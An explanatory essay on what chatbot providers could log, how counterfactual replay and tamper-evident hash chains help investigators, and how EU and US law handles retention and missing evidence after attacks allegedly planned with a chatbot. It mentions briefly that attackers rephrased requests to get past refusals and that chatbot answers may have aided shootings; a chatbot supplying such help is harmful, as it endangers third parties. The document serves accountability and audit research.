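A jury dividing fault between a company and a killer needs to know what the chatbot told him and what the company's staff knew about him. A provider could have recorded much of the information still in dispute over the Florida and Tumbler Ridge shootings at the time. Some of the rest, such as what an attacker would have done if the chatbot had refused to help, wouldn't be in any log.

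### What a provider should record

A logging specification should start from what investigators will have to establish. They need to know what the attacker asked, what he saw in reply, and when. To estimate what a refusal would have changed, they also need to know how the same system would have responded if he had tried again. If someone claims the company should have acted, investigators need to know what its filters detected and what its staff decided.

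| What to record | What investigators can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Every message, word for word | What the attacker asked and what he read |
| The time of each message, with its time zone | Whether an answer came before the purchase or journey that it allegedly prompted |
| Model version | Whether an update made the answer more likely |
| System instructions | Whether the answer resulted from the model's training or from how a company had told it to behave |
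| Stored memory, as it stood that day | Why the chatbot assumed something that nobody had mentioned in that conversation |
| Sampling settings | Whether the answer was typical of the system or a rare result |
| Safety-filter results | Whether the system detected danger, and how early |
| Refusals | How persistent he was, and whether he later got the same material by rephrasing |
| Tool actions, such as web searches | Whether the information came from the model or from a page he could have found himself |
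| Linked accounts, and the evidence for each link | Whether a ban worked, and whether the record is complete |
| Staff decisions on flagged accounts | What the company knew, and who decided not to act |

Even a word-for-word export can omit messages that mattered. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that users can edit an earlier prompt or ask for a new answer, so one conversation may split into several branches. If the export includes only the last branch, it will omit an answer that the attacker read, copied into a notebook and then replaced. A filter may also remove an answer after its first few lines have appeared on the screen, so the log should record both what the model generated and what the user saw.

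Sampling settings matter because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random choices. With both, engineers can sometimes reproduce an answer exactly. They also need the model itself, not just its version number, so a provider should keep retired versions for as long as it keeps the logs.

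Many filters give each message a score and flag it only if the score is above a threshold. The log should include the scores of messages that fell just short and the threshold in force at the time. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the filter missed a dangerous message completely or almost caught it.

A record of staff decisions could settle much of the argument about what OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025. For each flagged account, the record should list who read which chats, what each person recommended, who made the final decision and why. The provider needs the same record for accounts it decided not to report, so that a court can compare the decisions.

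### Replaying a conversation with one answer changed

With these records, investigators can use counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a conversation with one answer changed:

1. They restore the model, instructions, memory, settings and conversation as they stood just before the disputed answer.
2. They rerun that point many times without changing anything. If the recorded answer almost never appears, either the restoration is faulty or the answer was unusual.
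3. They replace the disputed answer with the one in the chosen baseline, such as a refusal.
4. They continue the conversation from there, with the original answer in one set of runs and the replacement in another.
5. They compare the two sets, for example by counting how often the user ends up with the information.

Suppose the user gets a usable plan in 80 of 100 runs with the original answer and in 30 of 100 with a refusal. If the runs are realistic, the refusal would have cut the chance of getting the plan from this chatbot by 50 percentage points.

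Step 2 is useful even without the others. If the chatbot gives the information in only 3% of reruns, someone who tried 20 times would still have a 46% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.97^20), assuming the attempts are independent. A single refusal would then have made less difference than it seems, even if the company calls the answer a freak result.

The fourth step is the weak one because the user's next message was a reply to the answer he actually got, and it may make no sense after a refusal. Investigators can ask another AI model to play the user, but the result then depends on how well that model imitates him.

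### CausalFlow and Audita

Two systems published in 2026 automate replay for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to failed tasks. For each step of a failed attempt, the program gets three small corrections from a language model and works out whether the agent would have succeeded with each one. If any of them would have led to success, the program marks that step as causally responsible for the failure.

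CausalFlow found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% for school maths problems, 44.5% for medical questions, 41.2% for programming and 21.9% for difficult web searches. However, the researchers reran only the programming tasks and used a model to predict the outcomes of the others. A simpler method, in which the model criticized and revised its own answer, fixed 80.3% of the programming failures but made larger changes.

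CausalFlow counts a step as responsible if some better step would have worked. That rule is reasonable for repairing software but too broad for attributing an attack. Almost any long conversation contains a point where an inspired reply might have changed the user's mind, but that doesn't make the ordinary reply he got a cause of the attack. Investigators should choose the replacement reply in advance, such as the refusal the company's own policy required, rather than search for one that changes the outcome.

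*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is a more elaborate system for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It scores the rest using Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, then reruns events to check each suspected cause. It reports separately whether each agent breached a duty, so it can find that an agent was careless but did not cause the accident.

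Du and Chen measured how far these scores were from the correct ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For failures by a team of agents solving maths problems, the full version of Audita had an average error of 0.170, compared with 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, while the language models always named a culprit, even though they could answer "NONE".

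These results make Audita look somewhat better than it is, because Du and Chen defined the correct scores using the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The robot accidents were simulations, though the researchers based their structures on real accident reports. The researchers also tested a reduced version of Audita on 184 ordinary logs that it couldn't rerun. It identified the agent at fault in 41% of them, compared with 41% to 51% for the language models. Police who receive a chat log without access to the original model face much the same limitation.

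Even with access, replaying a commercial chatbot may not give an exact match. Du and Chen found that processing several requests at once can slightly change a model's arithmetic, which is enough to prevent one. They got exact results only by keeping the model and software unchanged and running one replay at a time. Otherwise, replay gives a statistical estimate.

Replaying a recorded conversation with the same chatbot can help estimate the chance that it would have complied on a later attempt. Replay can't show whether the attacker would have made that attempt, asked a friend or given up, and the estimate of substitution depends mostly on which of these the attacker would have done.

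A provider's logs could supply some evidence about groups of users. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score 0.70 or more. Users whose requests scored 0.69 and 0.71 probably differ very little, except that the first group got an answer and the second got a refusal. Researchers could compare what the two groups did next to estimate how often a refusal leads people to rephrase or drop the subject. They wouldn't see who went to a rival provider, and few of the users would be planning violence.

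### Showing that nobody has altered the log

A provider being sued over its chatbot's answers usually holds the main copy of those answers, so investigators need a way to detect changes. One method is a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the one before. If H is the hashing function and m1, m2 and m3 are the first three entries:

h1 = H(m1)

h2 = H(m2, h1)

h3 = H(m3, h2)

Changing m1 changes h1, which changes h2 and h3, so an honest outsider who has kept a copy of h3 can detect the change. If no outsider had a copy, the provider could alter the first entry and recalculate all the hashes without being detected. The provider should therefore send the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals, with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

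A Merkle tree does the same for many conversations at once. The provider combines their hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash is left. For a million conversations this takes 20 rounds, so the provider needs about 20 hashes to prove that one conversation belongs to the sealed log, without revealing the others.

Xing and colleagues combine both methods. Their system links the messages in each branch of a conversation into a chain, then combines the branches into a hash for the conversation and the conversations into a hash for the account. The user's device and the company's server both sign the account's hash, so neither can rewrite the record alone. When the user deletes a conversation, the system leaves a marker in its place. In a prototype test with 21 KB of text, the security data increased the size by only 0.9%.

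Du and Chen tried to forge their own records, with and without signatures. The forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy but changed nothing on the signed copy. Deleting messages from the signed record removed information, but Audita flagged each deletion and reported a wider range of possible responsibility.

The same approach would work for a chat log with gaps. Suppose an attacker relied on ten pieces of information. The surviving chats supplied four, other sources supplied two, and the remaining four might have come from chats he deleted. An honest estimate of the chatbot's share would be between 40% and 80%.

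Tamper evidence protects only what the provider logged, so it can't reveal a second account that nobody has linked to the first.

### Retention and privacy

Keeping a permanent record of what hundreds of millions of people tell a chatbot would be dangerous, because it would include illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, and a hacker, a divorce lawyer or a hostile government might get hold of it. European and Californian law give people a right to have companies delete their personal data, with exceptions such as when the law requires a company to keep it. European law also makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim.

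According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company's policy is to remove a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. Chats the user doesn't delete can stay in the account much longer. When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days unless the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

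From May 2025, the preservation order in the New York Times suit overrode much of that policy. Willison noted that it covered even temporary private chats. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reconsider, and he refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Someone planning a murder has a stronger reason to delete chats, but most people who delete them are not hiding a crime.

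OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and gave access only to a small, audited legal and security team. The October agreement ended the general duty to preserve chats, but only for those marked for deletion from 26 September onward. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to hold the earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would continue to preserve output from certain accounts.

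By chance, the order covered both the month when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account and the last weeks of Soelberg's life. If either deleted chats during those periods, copies may still exist. Lawyers in those cases should ask for them, although OpenAI says it can use the stored data only to meet legal obligations.

The usual alternative is to delete quickly and rely on legal holds, which suspend deletion of particular records once someone expects a lawsuit or investigation. This protects most users well, but the hold often comes too late. Suppose an attacker plans for 240 days and deletes each chat the same evening, and the provider learns of the attack ten days afterwards. If the provider erases deleted chats after 30 days, only those from the last 20 days remain, a twelfth of the planning period.

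A better compromise is to keep records from flagged accounts for longer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users, a rule like this would apply to 1,009 people, including nine of the ten future attackers. It would miss the tenth, and it might also miss someone like Soelberg if his chats were full of delusions but never mentioned violence.

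Encryption can reduce the risk to the innocent people in that group. The provider could split the key with an independent custodian, so that neither could read a stored chat alone. The custodian would release its part only under a court order, and both would destroy their parts when the retention period ended. This would still depend on the custodian refusing weak requests, and it wouldn't protect the user from a bad court order.

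Researchers and courts can sometimes work with logs that don't identify users. In the copyright case, OpenAI had to produce a de-identified sample of 20 million logs from the tens of billions it keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A similar sample could show how often ChatGPT refuses a certain kind of request, but it would be useless for reconstructing one attacker's conversations or finding any other account he used.

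### What no provider's log contains

A company that publishes a model for download receives no record when somebody runs it on their own computer. Requiring such models to keep logs would achieve little, because the user controls the computer and can change the software. In Murtuza's tests, described earlier, some local setups left no trace of a conversation.

A provider's log also omits what the user asked other chatbots, read in books or heard from friends. If a business builds an app on a zero-retention service, the company that runs the model may have no logs, and investigators will have to ask the business for its records.

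Du and Chen measured a small version of this problem by leaving 31% of their agents' coordination out of the record. Audita then did not detect 0.157 of the responsibility, on a scale where each agent's score runs from 0 to 1, but it didn't assign any of that to the wrong agent. For a human attacker, far more than 31% of what matters will usually be unrecorded.

### Current duties to keep records and report incidents

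The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed record-keeping duties, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because a user plans a crime with it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets minimum contents for these records only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant to risks and monitoring. The article does not expressly require records of verbatim messages, the model version or staff decisions.

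Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use high-risk systems in their work. Six months would have been too short in Tumbler Ridge, because a log from June 2025 could have been deleted in December and the attack took place the following February.

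These duties haven't started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for certain other serious cases. Providers must report sooner if they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the rules on what counts as high-risk apply.

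Under Article 73, a provider may not alter a system after an incident in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule would be valuable for chatbots too. If a company replaced a model immediately after learning of an attack, it might make people safer but also destroy the means of replaying the conversation. Keeping a copy of the old model would avoid that conflict.

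Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A killing planned with a chatbot could count as a serious incident if the model's help contributed to it, but the article sets no period for keeping users' chats.

The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office order a company to keep data needed to check whether it is complying with the Act. This power covers systems like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the service. But the office can use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a bereaved family can't count on getting evidence from the office.

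California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve something like expert-level help with a biological weapon or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings fall outside that definition.

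SB 53 also contains a crude test of marginal contribution. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Like OpenAI's replies about Las Vegas and Florida, this test doesn't account for whether a particular attacker would have found the information. The law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of some safety documents for five years, but not to keep any chats.

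No general duty in either place would therefore have required OpenAI to keep Van Rootselaar's chats until the attack. In most cases, providers set their own policies on how long to keep chats, unless a court or an investigator intervenes.

### Who bears the doubt in American courts

Missing records normally hurt the claimant, who has to prove causation. But American courts can resolve some of the doubt against a company that should have kept the evidence.

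Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring an AI company from making an argument that its missing logs might have disproved. Before telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

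Federal judges use this power. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Google's employees had let internal chats be deleted automatically while the company had a duty to keep them. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

The duty to preserve records begins when a party should reasonably expect litigation. A provider that routinely deletes an unremarkable user's chats, and learns weeks later that he has killed someone, has probably done nothing wrong under Rule 37(e). The case is less clear if the provider had banned him for planning an attack before deleting the chats. A victim's family could argue that a lawsuit was foreseeable from the time of the ban, and the company could reply that hardly any banned users go on to attack anyone.

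OpenAI has recently both faced and made accusations of failing to preserve records. The New York Times (2026) and other news plaintiffs alleged in July that OpenAI had failed to preserve billions of ChatGPT output logs. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury about the deletions. In a separate case, OpenAI (2026) accused Elon Musk's company xAI of losing relevant communications and objected to xAI's answers about disappearing messages.

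A similar order after an attack would affect the estimate. In the example with ten pieces of information, a jury that presumed the deleted chats were unfavourable to the company could treat the chatbot's share as 80%, whereas the family can prove only 40% without that presumption. Neither figure is the probability that the attack would have failed without the chatbot, and a presumption about the deleted chats can't establish what the attacker would have done if the chatbot had refused.

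### The new European directive

The EU's new product-liability directive (2024/2853) won't apply to the attacks described so far, because it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It could apply to later attacks in Europe, and it gives claimants more help with missing evidence than Rule 37(e) does, because they don't have to show that anyone deliberately lost or hid the evidence.

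Under Article 9, a claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

The court must separately presume a causal link if the claimant has established the defect and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with it. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, they need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whichever was too difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

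The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a company can't disclose chats that it has lawfully deleted. A company that keeps very little is therefore less exposed to the presumption of a defect than one that keeps a full log and refuses to produce it. To close the gap, a legislature would have to set a minimum retention period, which would reduce users' privacy.

The directive doesn't exclude harm done through a user's crime. An injured person can claim even if they never used the product. The directive's introduction gives the example of a third party exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity, which is often a crime. A chatbot whose safeguards failed when a user simply rephrased a request might be defective in a similar sense.

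But the claimant still has to prove causation or qualify for a presumption, and the directive leaves the meaning of causation largely to national law. A court could decide that a deliberate killing broke the chain of causation, or that a shooting isn't a typical result of weak safeguards. Technical complexity may explain why a family can't prove how a model works, but it doesn't explain well why they don't know what the killer would otherwise have done.

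The company could also argue that the claim is about information, which the directive's introduction says isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Victims of a chatbot user would therefore do better to challenge the design of the safeguards than the content of one answer. The directive probably covers some violent attacks on that basis, but no court has yet applied it to one.
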